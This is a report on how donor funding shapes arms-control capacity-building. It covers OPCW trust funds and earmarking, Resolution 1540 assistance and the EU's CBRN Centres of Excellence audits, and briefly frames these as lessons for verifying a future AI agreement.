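# Donor funding and the durability of treaty capacity-building assistance, with lessons for AI verification

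## What treaty capacity-building assistance is and who pays for it

Capacity-building assistance is the training, equipment, advice and money that outsiders give a state so that it can carry out its treaty obligations itself. Arms control treaties require every member to pass laws, submit declarations, admit inspectors and control what crosses its borders, and many members lack the staff and laboratories to do this. Richer states pay for the assistance, partly through international organisations and partly through their own programmes. People working on chemical and nuclear arms control have long asked whether the capacity lasts after the payments end and whose purposes it serves. These questions are topical again because an international agreement on advanced AI would need verifiers in many states that have none today.

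### Why an inspectorate needs capable states

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks that they comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) put the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, at about 500. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites. Member states have budgeted for 241 industry inspections in 2027. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed this number as a return to an earlier level.

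An inspectorate of that size cannot find out on its own which of the world's chemical plants matter, so it relies on companies and officials in each country. A company that makes a chemical on the treaty's control lists has to tell its government, and it will do so reliably only if national law requires it to and sets a penalty. A government office, the national authority, collects the companies' figures, checks them for discrepancies and sends a declaration to the OPCW, which uses these declarations to decide where to inspect. When inspectors arrive, officials have to admit them, escort them to the plant and make sure its managers are ready. Customs officers check shipments of listed chemicals against the paperwork, and sometimes need a laboratory to identify the contents. If part of this system is missing, the inspectors receive a blank or faulty declaration, and they may be unable to tell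 a country with nothing to declare from one where nobody looked.

The national authority at the centre of this chain may need only one or two people inside an existing ministry if the state has little chemical industry, the OPCW notes. All but one of the 193 members have set up a national authority. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), only 166 had reported an implementing law by July 2025. In 130 of them, the law covered all the "initial measures", a minimum list that includes definitions, penalties and controls on trade in the listed chemicals. The remaining 27 members had reported no law, and only nine of them answered the Secretariat's request for an update that year.

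Three articles of the Convention govern most of the help that states receive:

- Article VII, on national implementation, obliges each state to turn the treaty's bans into domestic law and to designate a national authority.
- Article X gives a state that faces chemical attack, or the threat of one, a right to assistance such as detectors, protective equipment and antidotes.
- Article XI promotes the peaceful use of chemistry, and the OPCW runs much of its laboratory training under it.

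UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors through criminal laws, physical protection, border policing and export controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and helps them protect nuclear and radioactive material from theft.

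Resolution 1540 placed these duties on nearly every government but provided no money. The International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee* (2012) records that several states complained of the burden on their already strained capacities. The Council responded with a paragraph recognising that some states might need help and inviting others "in a position to do so" to offer it. This left donors free to decide whether to help, as they are with much of the assistance under the CWC.

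### Three channels for the money

An organisation's regular budget comes mainly from assessed contributions, which member states are obliged to pay. At the OPCW, the Director-General drafts the budget, an Executive Council of 41 states reviews it, and the Conference of all the members approves it. Both bodies decide by a two-thirds majority, so the United States cannot set the programme alone, although it pays the largest share, 22 per cent. This channel's weakness is its small size. In 2021, the Congressional Research Service reported that members were holding their assessed contributions to zero nominal growth, so any inflation reduced what the money could buy.

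Voluntary contributions are money or goods that a donor chooses to give on top of its assessed share. The organisation usually keeps them in a trust fund, a separate account for a stated purpose. The donor may also earmark the money, which means tying it to a named purpose, region or country. The OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) contains many small examples. Germany paid in full for a course in Athens in May 2025 for chemists from African customs laboratories. South Korea funded a workshop in Seoul for Asian member states on chemical safety and the peaceful uses of chemistry. For another customs course, in November 2024, Germany helped pay for the African participants and China lent trainers. Earmarking may have matched what the recipients wanted, but it gave a customs chemist in Ghana a source of funds that a colleague in Mongolia, who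 attended the same November course, did not have.

In the third channel, the donor keeps control of the money and runs the project itself, through its own agencies or contractors and by agreement with the recipient. The European Union and the United States both have large programmes of this kind. The CWC allows for them. The OPCW's *Article X Assistance and Protection Against Chemical Weapons* sets out a state's right to request and provide help bilaterally, without going through the OPCW.

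The Security Council committee that follows up on resolution 1540 is mostly a broker between these channels. A state that wants help writes to the committee, which passes the request to governments and organisations that have offered assistance. The *Matchmaking Overview* (2024) from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, lists what a state may ask for, such as help drafting laws, detection equipment, licensing software and training in border control. Benin and Guatemala had requests on the 1540 Committee's *What's New?* page in July 2025, but no donor has to respond to such requests. According to the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the committee's own experts can help with reports and plans, but only as far as its resources and voluntary contributions allow.

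### One project from request to closure

A hypothetical coastal state has a busy port, almost no chemical industry and a national authority of two people in its trade ministry. Most of the steps below follow OPCW practice.

The two officials start with the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a guide to reviewing their country's circumstances, the other offices involved, and the gaps in implementation. They use it to write an action plan for two or three years that gives every item a responsible agency, a budget and a deadline. They decide that the worst gap is at the port, where the customs laboratory cannot identify the listed chemicals. Their minister signs a request to the OPCW for training and a mass spectrometer, which identifies a substance from the masses of its fragments.

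In The Hague, programme officers check whether the request fits an existing programme and whether there is room for it in the regular budget, which member states fixed the year before. They find one place on a general course and need a donor for anything more. A foreign ministry in a richer country has money for border security in that region, which it must commit before its financial year ends, and it agrees to pay for three chemists and the instrument. The donor has thereby decided the region, the subject and the timetable. If the two officials had put a new criminal law at the top of their list, this money would not have been available for it.

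The Secretariat and a host laboratory abroad then decide what the course will teach. The national authority nominates the chemists, and the Secretariat accepts or refuses them. The course lasts two weeks and ends with a test and a questionnaire. A supplier installs the spectrometer. The Secretariat sends the donor a final report (three people trained, one device installed), and the donor's officials decide to close the project rather than pay for another phase.

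The next step is handover, when equipment, duties and costs pass to the recipient. The spectrometer needs gas, spare parts, calibration and a service contract. The chemists need salaries and, in a few years, retraining. The head of customs and the finance ministry decide whether to meet these recurrent costs, and neither need have taken part in any earlier step. The action plan had a budget column, but the plan covered three years at most, and the instrument should last longer. If the finance ministry refuses, the files in The Hague and in the donor's capital will still list the project as complete.

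### Why output counts do not show durability

Durability means that a capacity still has staff, funding and use some years after donor support has ended. Under the OPCW guide, states should plan for both short-term outputs and long-term outcomes. Most of the published figures are outputs, which are sound measures of activity and can be counted at the time of the event. In the year to August 2025, the OPCW held 35 capacity-building events under Article XI for 882 participants from 122 states. *1540 in Focus* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that the 1540 Committee took part in 26 outreach events between August 2025 and March 2026.

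Kenya shows that a country can receive a lot of assistance and still lack some of the capacity it needs. Kenyans attended at least a dozen of the OPCW's courses, workshops and conferences that same year. A Kenyan laboratory received British-funded help towards OPCW accreditation, and India's national authority exchanged visits with Kenya's as a mentor. Kenya has belonged to the Convention since April 1997, but in July 2025 the OPCW still listed it as having only a draft implementing law. The training may well have been excellent, but training chemists does not get a law passed, and counting the chemists trained would not have shown that Kenya lacked one.

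Counts of laws come closer to measuring durable capacity, because a statute stays in force after the trainers leave. But the OPCW's figures rely on states' own reports, and when a state does not reply, the Secretariat generally leaves its previous entry unchanged. The 130 states listed with full coverage include Comoros, last updated in 2011, and Kiribati and Niue, last updated in 2010. The 1540 Committee, which keeps a similar tally, found in its *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) that the average number of measures on record per state had risen from 93 to 128 in three years. However, the committee warns that a mark in its table does not necessarily mean that the state has met the obligation in full.

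Satisfaction surveys add little on this point. In an OPCW survey of people who attended its chemical safety and security courses between 2022 and 2024, 76 per cent rated the programme excellent and 96 per cent had shared what they learned with colleagues. Among national authorities, 86 per cent saw a positive effect on national capabilities or on implementation. None of the published questions covered whether respondents still held the jobs they were trained for. The OPCW says it follows participants' careers, but it gives no figure for how many stay.

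Laboratory capacity can be measured more rigorously. The OPCW tests laboratories with unknown samples before designating them to analyse samples from its inspections, and they must keep passing such tests to stay designated. An Algerian police laboratory earned designation for environmental samples in April 2024 after a partnership with a German military institute. This is evidence of real capacity because an outside body tested the laboratory. If it is still passing some years after the last German training session, in January 2025, that will be evidence that the capacity is durable.

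### Three claims and the evidence that would test them

Critics commonly say that donor-funded assistance follows the donors' priorities, that it fades when the funding ends, and that the trained staff soon leave. A programme could have one of these problems without the others.

The claim about priorities concerns donor steering, meaning the payer's influence, intended or not, over who receives help, what help they receive and what it is for. Spending that matches a donor's interests is easy to find. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that the State Department allocates US voluntary funding for the OPCW according to US policy priorities. Such a match is weak evidence of steering if the recipient wanted the same thing, so the informative cases are those in which donor and recipient want different things. The claim gains support if needs that recipients rank first go unfunded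 while a donor's favoured subject goes ahead, or if a programme changes its topics after an election in the donor's country. It loses support if projects follow the recipients' own ranking, or if donors give without conditions. An OPCW survey already provides modest evidence against the claim. Of the national authorities surveyed, 77 per cent said that the chemical safety programme sufficiently reflected their country's priorities, and the other 23 per cent said that it partly did. However, they were judging a single programme and answering the organisation that provides it.

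Testing whether capacity fades requires a return visit a few years after the last payment. An idle instrument, vacant posts and a missing budget line would support the claim, while a laboratory operating on national money would count against it. The findings can mislead, because war or a fiscal crisis may destroy a capacity that would otherwise have lasted, or a second donor may sustain one that would otherwise have lapsed. The British-funded project for laboratories in Africa and Latin America, which helped the Kenyan laboratory and three others, had reached its sixth phase by 2025. Repeated renewal can be expected both of a project that works and of one whose beneficiaries cannot manage without it, and the two can be told apart only once the funding ends.

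Testing the claim about staff requires tracing individual trainees and comparing the share who have left with the share among untrained colleagues, since civil servants change posts everywhere. Departures also do less harm where a successor takes over the work. There are signs of a problem. A few states told the OPCW that staff turnover and poor record-keeping made it hard even to report on their own laws. Some governments' submissions described less complete legislation than they had reported in earlier years, which the Secretariat attributes partly to weak knowledge management. A study of retention also has to decide beforehand whose capacity it is measuring. The OPCW's flagship course for chemists and engineers, the Associate Programme, has taken 639 people since it began, and the OPCW notes with approval that a number of them later joined its own Secretariat. Each of these hires adds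 to the OPCW's capacity but leaves a vacancy at any national authority that had counted on that person.

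## How voluntary contributions shape what the OPCW can do

Voluntary contributions made up only about 15 per cent of the OPCW's revenue in 2024, but they support almost half of all activities in one branch of the Secretariat. Donors choose what each contribution is for, and their influence depends partly on the terms they attach.

### A Dutch gift for Ukraine

On 19 December 2023, the Dutch ambassador and the OPCW's Director-General signed an agreement for a contribution of EUR 500,000. The money went into the Trust Fund for the Implementation of Article X, and the Netherlands earmarked it for assistance and protection work related to Ukraine (OPCW, 2023). Article X covers help against chemical attack, so the choice of fund restricted the money to that purpose, and the earmark restricted it further to Ukraine. The ambassador called the gift an example of Dutch support for Ukraine.

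The OPCW limits the purposes for which donors can give money. Only the Director-General or the Conference of member states can set up a trust fund, and its activities must fit the OPCW's policies. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), which cover 2024, list 23 such funds, for purposes ranging from missions in Syria to internships in The Hague. Within a fund, the agreement with a donor can be much narrower. It may require the OPCW to hold a workshop in a certain region, bring a research project to a certain stage, or refund whatever it does not spend. Accountants call this kind of requirement a performance obligation.

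The timing of payments also matters because the Secretariat can generally commit trust fund money only once it has the cash. Some donors pay part of the sum at the start and the rest when they receive a final report. At the end of 2024, donors still owed EUR 3.1 million under signed agreements. The OPCW was also already holding EUR 747,000, most of it from France, for which the parties had not yet finalised an agreement.

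The Dutch gift supports a programme that provides Ukraine with equipment, advice and training. The OPCW (2024) reports that during 2024 the Secretariat made several technical assistance visits to Ukraine, trained 60 Ukrainian experts in sampling and detection, and taught 60 first responders online. These results cannot be attributed to individual donors, who had together given at least EUR 4.52 million for Ukraine since February 2022. On 10 December 2024 the Netherlands signed for another EUR 500,000 with the same earmark, which suggests that it approved of the results.

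A donor can also reject a cost that the OPCW has charged to its contribution. At the end of 2023, the OPCW had EUR 50,000 set aside for costs that one donor had rejected, and it used up this provision in 2024. The sum is small, but the OPCW has to pay rejected costs from other money, so project staff have a good reason to keep to the agreed terms even when they see a better use for the funds. The OPCW may also have to return any unspent balance.

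Seven chemical detector kits illustrate how such terms can delay help. The OPCW bought the kits in January 2023 with EUR 56,000 from a donor, under an agreement that required it to transfer them to training institutions in a specified region. About two years later, at the end of 2024, it still had all seven in storage. The Secretariat told its external auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, that finding suitable institutions had taken time. It later found recipients for five of the kits and expected to hand them over by the end of 2025. The delay arose because the donor and the Secretariat had settled on the equipment and the region before anyone had found an institution to use the kits, though one small purchase proves little about the OPCW's work in general.

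### Where the money went in 2024

The OPCW's revenue in 2024 was EUR 90.1 million, including EUR 76.4 million from assessed contributions and EUR 13.2 million from voluntary contributions. Of the assessed money, EUR 7.5 million went to international cooperation and assistance, the programme that covers help under Articles VII, X and XI. The table gives the OPCW's figures for each fund, in millions of euros.

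| Trust fund | Revenue 2023 | Revenue 2024 | Share of 2024 revenue | Cash received 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria missions | 2.52 | 5.99 | 45% | 6.71 |
| Article X | 1.60 | 2.46 | 19% | 3.44 |
| EU | 0.92 | 1.56 | 12% | 0.19 |
| Security and business continuity | 1.38 | 1.54 | 12% | 0.20 |
| Training | 0.66 | 0.77 | 6% | 1.23 |
| Centre for Chemistry and Technology | 2.26 | 0.66 | 5% | none |
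| Other funds | 1.59 | 0.27 | 2% | 1.22 |
| Total | 10.92 | 13.24 | 100% | 12.99 |

The largest item, the Syria fund, pays for the OPCW's own work on eliminating the Syrian chemical weapons programme and establishing the facts about alleged attacks, rather than for capacity-building. The security fund protects the OPCW's buildings and computers, and the fund for the Centre for Chemistry and Technology paid for a new laboratory and training site near The Hague. Excluding these three funds, voluntary revenue was EUR 4.8 million in 2023 and EUR 5.1 million in 2024. Total voluntary revenue rose by 21 per cent, but the part that could have gone to building capacity in member states grew by only about 6 per cent.

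Revenue also differs from cash, because the OPCW defers some gifts. It does so when an agreement contains performance obligations that it has not yet met and the donor has a history of reclaiming unspent money. It records other gifts as revenue straight away, even if the work lies in the future. For most of the large funds, the following sum comes close to the published figure:

revenue ≈ cash received + rise in what donors owe − rise in deferred revenue

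The EU fund received only EUR 0.19 million in cash, and the amount owed to it fell by the same sum, so the payment settled an old debt. Its deferred revenue fell from EUR 4.74 million to EUR 3.18 million, a drop of EUR 1.56 million that equals its entire revenue for the year. The OPCW was therefore fulfilling earlier obligations, and the 70 per cent rise in the fund's revenue does not mean that the EU became more generous in 2024.

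The training fund shows the opposite pattern. It received EUR 1.23 million, but the OPCW deferred more than it released, so it recorded EUR 0.77 million as revenue. Measured in cash rather than revenue, training's share was 9 to 10 per cent instead of 6, and Syria's was 52 per cent instead of 45. The accounts also list EUR 500,000 in Dutch cash for the Article X fund in 2024, which could be the gift of December 2023 or that of December 2024.

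While voluntary revenue was rising, spending from the trust funds and from special funds, which the OPCW fills mainly from its own budget surpluses, fell from EUR 10.9 million to EUR 7.9 million. The cash in the trust funds grew from EUR 22.8 million to EUR 28.1 million. Some of this money was no doubt waiting for projects already under way. Even so, it was enough to cover more than three years of spending at the lower level, and the OPCW could not simply move it to whichever member needed help most because the funds were restricted to particular purposes.

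Voluntary contributions pay for activities much more than for staff. Of the EUR 7.9 million, EUR 3.9 million went on consultants and contractors, EUR 1.5 million on travel and only EUR 1.0 million on employees. The regular budget paid 98 per cent of the OPCW's staff costs. In the international cooperation and assistance programme, EUR 3.4 million of the regular budget went on staff, which left about EUR 4.0 million for everything else. The Article X and training funds together had revenue of EUR 3.2 million. Donors' 15 per cent share of total revenue therefore greatly understates their effect on how many courses, visits and instruments the programme can provide. In June 2024, the Secretariat told member states that voluntary contributions supported almost half the activities of its Assistance and Protection Branch, which handles Article X.

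A gift can also create costs for members who did not give it. A smaller group of donors largely paid for the new centre's building, but the members as a whole now bear its running costs. In 2023, the OPCW transferred EUR 27 million in fixed assets, chiefly the centre's building and equipment, from the trust funds to its general fund, which members finance through assessed contributions. Depreciation on the OPCW's buildings, an estimate of the value they lose each year, came to EUR 0.9 million in 2024, and none of it was charged to the trust funds. The centre has been useful. It hosted 24 capacity-building activities in 2024, and the Ukrainian experts took their sampling course there.

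### Do donors distort priorities or meet urgent needs?

These figures could mean that donors are pulling the OPCW towards their own foreign policy concerns, or that they are paying for urgent work that the regular budget cannot cover. The second interpretation fits Syria well, because the OPCW's governing bodies took the decisions that the missions carry out, and the workload is hard to predict. Members approved the 2024 budget in November 2023. By May 2025, with a transitional government in Damascus, the Secretariat expected to need substantially more money for Syria, though perhaps only for a time. A budget that members settle in advance is hard to adjust to such changes. Inflation had already exposed this weakness in the previous budget. Members allowed for a 1.3 per cent rise in staff funding in 2022, when Dutch prices rose by 11.6 per cent, according to the OPCW's *Financial Statements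 of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2024). In 2024, however, the OPCW left EUR 6.5 million of its regular budget unspent, so a shortage of money explains less of that year's reliance on donors.

The Dutch gift for Ukraine is a similar case. The Dutch government had political reasons for giving, but Ukraine faced a real threat and had asked the OPCW for help. Because both governments wanted the same thing, the earmark is weak evidence that donors steer the OPCW's work.

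Regular spending on cooperation rose from EUR 6.5 million in 2023 to EUR 7.5 million in 2024 as the Syria money grew, and revenue in the Article X and training funds rose as well. These increases are some evidence that donors' favourite projects did not displace other help, but two years are too short a period to settle the matter, especially as the 2024 budget included an increase to make up for past inflation. Assessed money can also be unreliable. Members had originally budgeted EUR 7.7 million for cooperation and assistance in 2023, but the Secretariat spent 15 per cent less. That shortfall need not reflect donors' earmarks, because the Secretariat was holding back money across the regular budget to avoid overspending.

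The better evidence for steering comes from a fund that donors neglect. Since 1997, the OPCW has had a Voluntary Fund for Assistance, which can help any member that suffers or faces a chemical attack. In 2024, this fund received EUR 13,000 in contributions and earned EUR 43,000 in interest, while the Article X trust fund took in EUR 3.4 million. Part of the difference arises because the assistance fund is an emergency reserve, whereas training costs money every year. But the assistance fund held EUR 1.65 million for all 193 members at the end of 2024, and donors had given almost three times as much to Ukraine alone. A government that cared equally about every possible victim would have had good reason to put more into the common reserve.

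Governments can also promise assistance in advance under Article X, and many of these promises are old. In November 2024, the Secretariat wrote to 37 states that had not updated their offers for more than a decade, and three had replied by mid-January 2025. The external auditor had already recommended that the Secretariat press more members to contribute to the voluntary fund, and in 2025 the auditor classed this recommendation as only partly carried out.

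The evidence suggests that donors mostly add to the OPCW's work and decide where the additional work is done. Ukraine gained something that the regular budget would probably not have provided, and there is no sign that another country lost a course because of it. However, a less prominent country under the same threat would depend on attracting its own donors. Showing that earmarking had done harm would require a case in which the OPCW turned down such a country's request for lack of money while holding funds for use elsewhere. The accounts do not record requests, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

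A few governments make most of these choices. The United States gave EUR 4.5 million of the EUR 13.0 million in cash that the OPCW attributes to named donors for 2024, or 35 per cent, compared with its assessed share of 22 per cent. Together with the European Union, Canada, the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom, it supplied 84 per cent. It also gave 54 per cent of the training fund's cash. When the United States suspended foreign aid for a review on 24 January 2025, the OPCW was not waiting for any American payment and had already received EUR 3.5 million that it had yet to record as revenue. This gave the OPCW some short-term protection, but the suspension could still affect Syrian inspections, protection against chemical attack and ordinary training at the same time.

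### The dispute over Article XI

Developing states have long complained that the OPCW gives too much weight to security work and too little to Article XI, on the peaceful uses of chemistry. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, regularly calls for the full and non-discriminatory implementation of Article XI. These states regard access to chemical knowledge, equipment and trade as part of what they were promised when they accepted inspections and controls. The Secretariat replies that it bases its programmes on surveys of member states' needs.

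Some of the figures support the complaint. In 2024, the OPCW recorded no donor cash for three trust funds that would have directly helped poorer members. These were for the Associate Programme (its course for chemists and engineers), courses for national authorities, and buying instruments that separate and identify chemicals. The fund for regional seminars received EUR 258,000, all of it from Qatar and South Korea. Legal work also received little. The fund for Article VII received EUR 105,000, all of it from France, although 27 members had still not reported an implementing law in 2025.

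Article XI still receives funding. The Associate Programme continues without new money in its own trust fund because the regular budget and other funds can support the same kind of work. The training fund's 6 per cent does not measure spending on Article XI, since the OPCW created that fund for the much broader purpose of supporting its shift away from verifying the destruction of weapons stockpiles. Security and development also overlap in practice. A customs chemist who learns to identify a nerve agent precursor can use the same skill to detect pesticides and industrial pollutants.

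The OPCW also does not count services in kind as revenue, although they are common in training and include free meeting rooms, accommodation, laboratory work and instructors. A country that hosts a regional course may therefore bear much of its cost without adding to the totals above. This omission probably makes Article XI look less well supported than it is, and it hides the contributions of developing countries that host courses. The United Kingdom, Germany and Spain have paid for laboratory partnerships, which shows that some Western donors do support skills with peaceful uses.

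The Secretariat's reply about surveys addresses only part of the complaint. The Secretariat can use surveys to learn which courses members want and what those courses should teach, and national authorities' answers about the chemical safety programme suggest that this works reasonably well. But developing states also object to the amount of money, which surveys don't determine. If most members put laboratory training first, the Secretariat can design an excellent course and still have only enough money for 20 places, while a fund for another purpose has money left over.

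The two sides could test their claims by comparing the needs that members rank highest with the money and course places each need receives. The Secretariat took a step in this direction for Article X in June 2024, when it showed member states how the voluntary funds were distributed among regions. A similar breakdown for Article XI, including unmet requests and the value of in-kind services, would show whether the surveys determine what the OPCW provides or only what it offers to donors.

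## How projects are chosen, run and closed: the EU's CBRN Centres of Excellence

A donor that runs its own programme can let recipients propose the projects, as the European Union has done since 2010 through its CBRN Centres of Excellence. The centres help countries outside the EU deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, whether from terrorism, accidents or natural outbreaks of disease. They are networks of officials, with a small secretariat in each of eight regions. Countries join voluntarily, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which of their proposals to fund. The EU budgeted EUR 109 million for 2009 to 2013 and EUR 130 million for 2014 to 2020.

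Much of the evidence on how the programme works comes from a 2018 audit by the European Court of Auditors, *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence*. Between February and October 2017, the auditors studied the programme's records, interviewed EU and UN officials, and surveyed national coordinators (11 of 18 replied), EU delegations (14 of 18) and regional secretariats (five of eight). They also visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon, and interviewed 15 beneficiaries and three contractors. All three countries are close to the EU and two host a regional secretariat, so they were probably better connected to the programme than most. More than half of the partner countries were in sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia, which the auditors did not visit.

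### From questionnaire to proposal

A government that joins appoints a national focal point, an official who coordinates the programme at home, and forms a national team from the ministries and agencies with CBRN duties. The team fills in a needs assessment questionnaire of about 300 questions, such as whether the country has laws and institutions to keep dangerous materials safe. The country assesses itself, with help from scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. The team then writes a national action plan that sets priorities for filling the gaps it found.

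A region's focal points meet at a round table about twice a year, look for needs that several countries share, and draft a joint proposal. The regional secretariat sends the proposal to Brussels. UNICRI supplies each secretariat with a coordinator.

By October 2017, only 26 of the 58 partner countries had finished the questionnaire and only 18 had an action plan. Four of those plans did not follow the EU's method. Some governments were unstable or showed little interest, but others were waiting for help. The European Court of Auditors found that the Joint Research Centre had cut its staff time for the programme from 200 person-months in 2015 to 105 in 2017, and that countries waited an average of 19 months for a workshop on their questionnaire or plan.

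Most countries were therefore proposing projects without a finished plan. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 17/2014* (2015), EU governments had instead asked for national plans to become the tool for identifying new projects. Trapp (2017), in *The EU's CBRN Centres of Excellence Initiative After Six Years*, found that the links between needs assessments, plans and projects were often only implicit. This criticism carries some weight because Trapp is a chemical weapons specialist who served on four teams that evaluated the programme and is broadly favourable to it.

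A country could use the questionnaire to find out which capacities it lacked, but it received little guidance on which of these mattered most. The Commission replied that it asked national teams to consider how likely each risk was, and it promised to add a proper risk assessment to the method.

### Selection, delivery and closure

The Commission did not use risk to choose between proposals either. According to the European Court of Auditors, it took them first come, first served, hoping that this would encourage the regions to compete. The Commission objected that it was giving priority to the most ready proposals. Either rule favours regions whose officials can agree quickly and write well. At their first meeting on regional priorities, in April 2016, experts from South-East Asia produced seven proposals. All of them needed so much revision that the EU decided to station a technical expert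 in the region.

On average, more than 18 months passed between a proposal and the start of the project. The gap varied widely among the projects on the auditors' list. A project on CBRN laws and training in Africa, formulated in March 2013, began about six months later. A project on managing chemicals and chemical waste in South-East Asia, formulated in April 2014, did not begin until September 2017. During a wait that long, a country's needs can change and the officials who made the request may move to other jobs.

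Contractors carry out most of the work, usually in consortia. *International projects*, by the Polish research institute Łukasiewicz-IPO, lists work for the programme in central and eastern Africa, the Balkans and Black Sea region, and the Middle East. At least half of the projects the auditors considered also used experts from the partner countries. A typical project provides courses, study visits to Europe, handbooks and sometimes equipment, which may come under a separate contract. In South-East Europe, for example, a project to train emergency responders began in January 2015, and the contract for their equipment began 11 months later.

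A project can go wrong at this stage even if the region proposed it. Focal points on Africa's Atlantic coast found that contractors were offering activities that did not match local needs, because the written specifications were too vague. Local experts helped define the needs for two later projects, on food safety and the transport of dangerous goods. Elsewhere, contractors gave specialised training to first responders whose countries lacked basic equipment.

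The European Court of Auditors found that final evaluations took 19 months on average from the publication of the contractor's final report. All of them were desk-based, and a contractor's files can show a project's outputs but not whether those outputs last. A third of the evaluations remained incomplete because too many project documents were missing. Mid-term evaluations came when projects were almost over, too late for their recommendations to help. Outside experts visited some projects but had finished reports on only six of 60.

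### How far the EU steered the money

The auditors' 2014 and 2018 reports complicate the claim that donors steer assistance towards their own concerns. In its first audit of the programme, the European Court of Auditors (2014) concluded that the centres could help to reduce CBRN risks to the EU. It recommended concentrating the money where EU security was most at stake, in effect asking for more donor steering, and the Commission accepted this recommendation. It also recommended giving partner countries a larger part in starting and running projects. The two recommendations conflict whenever the partners' priorities differ from the EU's. By 2018 the auditors judged that the Commission had fully carried out the recommendation on partner countries but had not carried out the one on EU security.

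Starting with project 33 in March 2013, the regions proposed 20 projects and the Commission nine. Budgets on the auditors' list total about EUR 59 million for the regions' projects and EUR 28 million for the Commission's, nearly the same ratio. The programme grew from 43 partner countries at the time of the first audit to 58 in October 2017, while its average annual budget fell from about EUR 22 million to EUR 19 million. Divided equally among the 58 countries, the lower budget would provide roughly EUR 330,000 a year for each.

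The EU's home affairs department saw the most direct risks to the EU in the Middle East, North Africa and the former Soviet states to the east, but only a fifth of the partner countries were in these areas. The EU's intelligence centre considered a chemical attack or accident the most likely CBRN threat, yet only five of 66 projects dealt solely with chemical risks. The auditors' list shows that the regions had proposed four of those five. Of the nine projects that the Commission proposed from 2013, six concerned disease and three export controls. EU bodies evidently had different priorities, and on chemical risks some recipients were closer to the intelligence centre's view than the Commission was.

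In replies printed with the European Court of Auditors' report, the Commission disputed the Court's finding that it had failed to concentrate the money. It pointed out that outbreaks of Ebola and avian flu well outside the EU's neighbourhood had threatened Europeans. It added that many projects labelled as covering all CBRN risks included work on chemical risks, including a medical project that Middle Eastern countries had requested after the sarin attacks in Syria. These points are fair, and the money was not spread quite as evenly as the finding implies. The three regions containing the highest-risk countries received 43 per cent of project funding but had only about a third of the partners.

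The regions did not have a free choice either. The Commission wanted projects that several countries could share. This put the Middle East at a disadvantage, because Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon were preoccupied with the war in Syria and its refugees and had little interest in joint projects. A country with an urgent national need but no willing neighbours could lose out to a calmer region with a well-organised secretariat. From project 41 onwards, Africa's Atlantic coast received more than any other region.

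The count of 20 to nine probably also overstates the regions' independence. The list attributes an EU outreach project on export controls to a proposal from South-East Asia, although the Commission was running similar outreach elsewhere on its own initiative. It also attributes 17 of the first 31 projects to the regions, although the auditors found that partner countries had too little say in that period. The Commission acknowledged that it had begun to steer the round tables and guide proposals. Even without pressure, officials may propose projects they know the Commission likes to fund.

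A disagreement in 2017 gives clearer evidence of how much influence the partners had. The Commission had started using the network for counter-terrorism, cybercrime and other security work, mostly with money from other budgets. Several partner countries and regional secretariats worried that this would take the programme too far from CBRN risks. The Commission agreed that the scope should stay fairly narrow, but continued to defend using the network for other EU aims. The partners' objections therefore seem to have reduced the donor's influence but not ended it.

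### Georgia's plan as a tool for coordinating donors

Georgia adopted a national action plan for 2015 to 2019, with 30 priorities and 118 measures. It was one of the first partner countries to have a plan, and it wrote the plan without using the EU's questionnaire method. A council of Georgian agencies meets every year to discuss progress and invites donors. At a special meeting in November 2017, Georgian officials gave the donors a written assessment of what the country still needed.

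The European Court of Auditors reported several responses. Two EU member states offered help with emergency medicine, civil protection and the training of military CBRN units. A large donor from outside the EU announced that it would align all its future CBRN assistance to Georgia with the plan. The Commission's department for neighbouring countries used the needs assessment when preparing its own aid for 2018.

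With a plan of this kind, the recipient sets out its priorities before donors decide what to fund. In the hypothetical port project described earlier, the donor's budget determined the region and subject before the recipient's priorities were considered. In Georgia, donors had a list that the government had already written. They could use it to avoid paying for the same thing twice and to divide tasks, as the EU and the United States had done in some export-control work, where the EU trained staff and the Americans installed equipment. Because the plan lists 118 measures, anyone can also compare those that donors chose to fund with those they did not.

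The donors could still choose the measures that suited them, and a promise to align future aid with a plan may change little if the plan is long enough to include almost anything. The Commission also still saw structural weaknesses in Georgia's coordination, but few other countries had got as far as Georgia. The vast majority of EU delegations surveyed said they had not yet held donor coordination meetings with member states, and most had not looked for more money for CBRN work.

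### Did local choice make results last?

In 2014 the auditors recommended a larger role for partner countries, expecting this to give those countries a sense of ownership that would make the results last. In 2018 they found that local ownership had grown, but the vast majority of the projects they examined had made no provision for sustaining their results, and only a handful of training activities had continued after the project ended. CBRN risks were not a top priority for the governments concerned, so little national money was available to continue the work.

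The European Court of Auditors' audit came too early to show that local choice does not produce durability, although its results look like strong evidence of this. The table groups the projects on the Court's list by who proposed them. It leaves out technical support for the secretariats, one project of mixed origin and one that never received a contract.

| Projects | Proposed by | Number | Total budget (EUR million) | Due to end by October 2017 |
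|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 | Regions | 17 | 12.0 | 16 |
| 1 to 32 | Commission | 14 | 8.0 | 14 |
| 33 to 66 | Regions | 20 | 59.0 | 2 |
| 33 to 66 | Commission | 9 | 28.2 | 2 |

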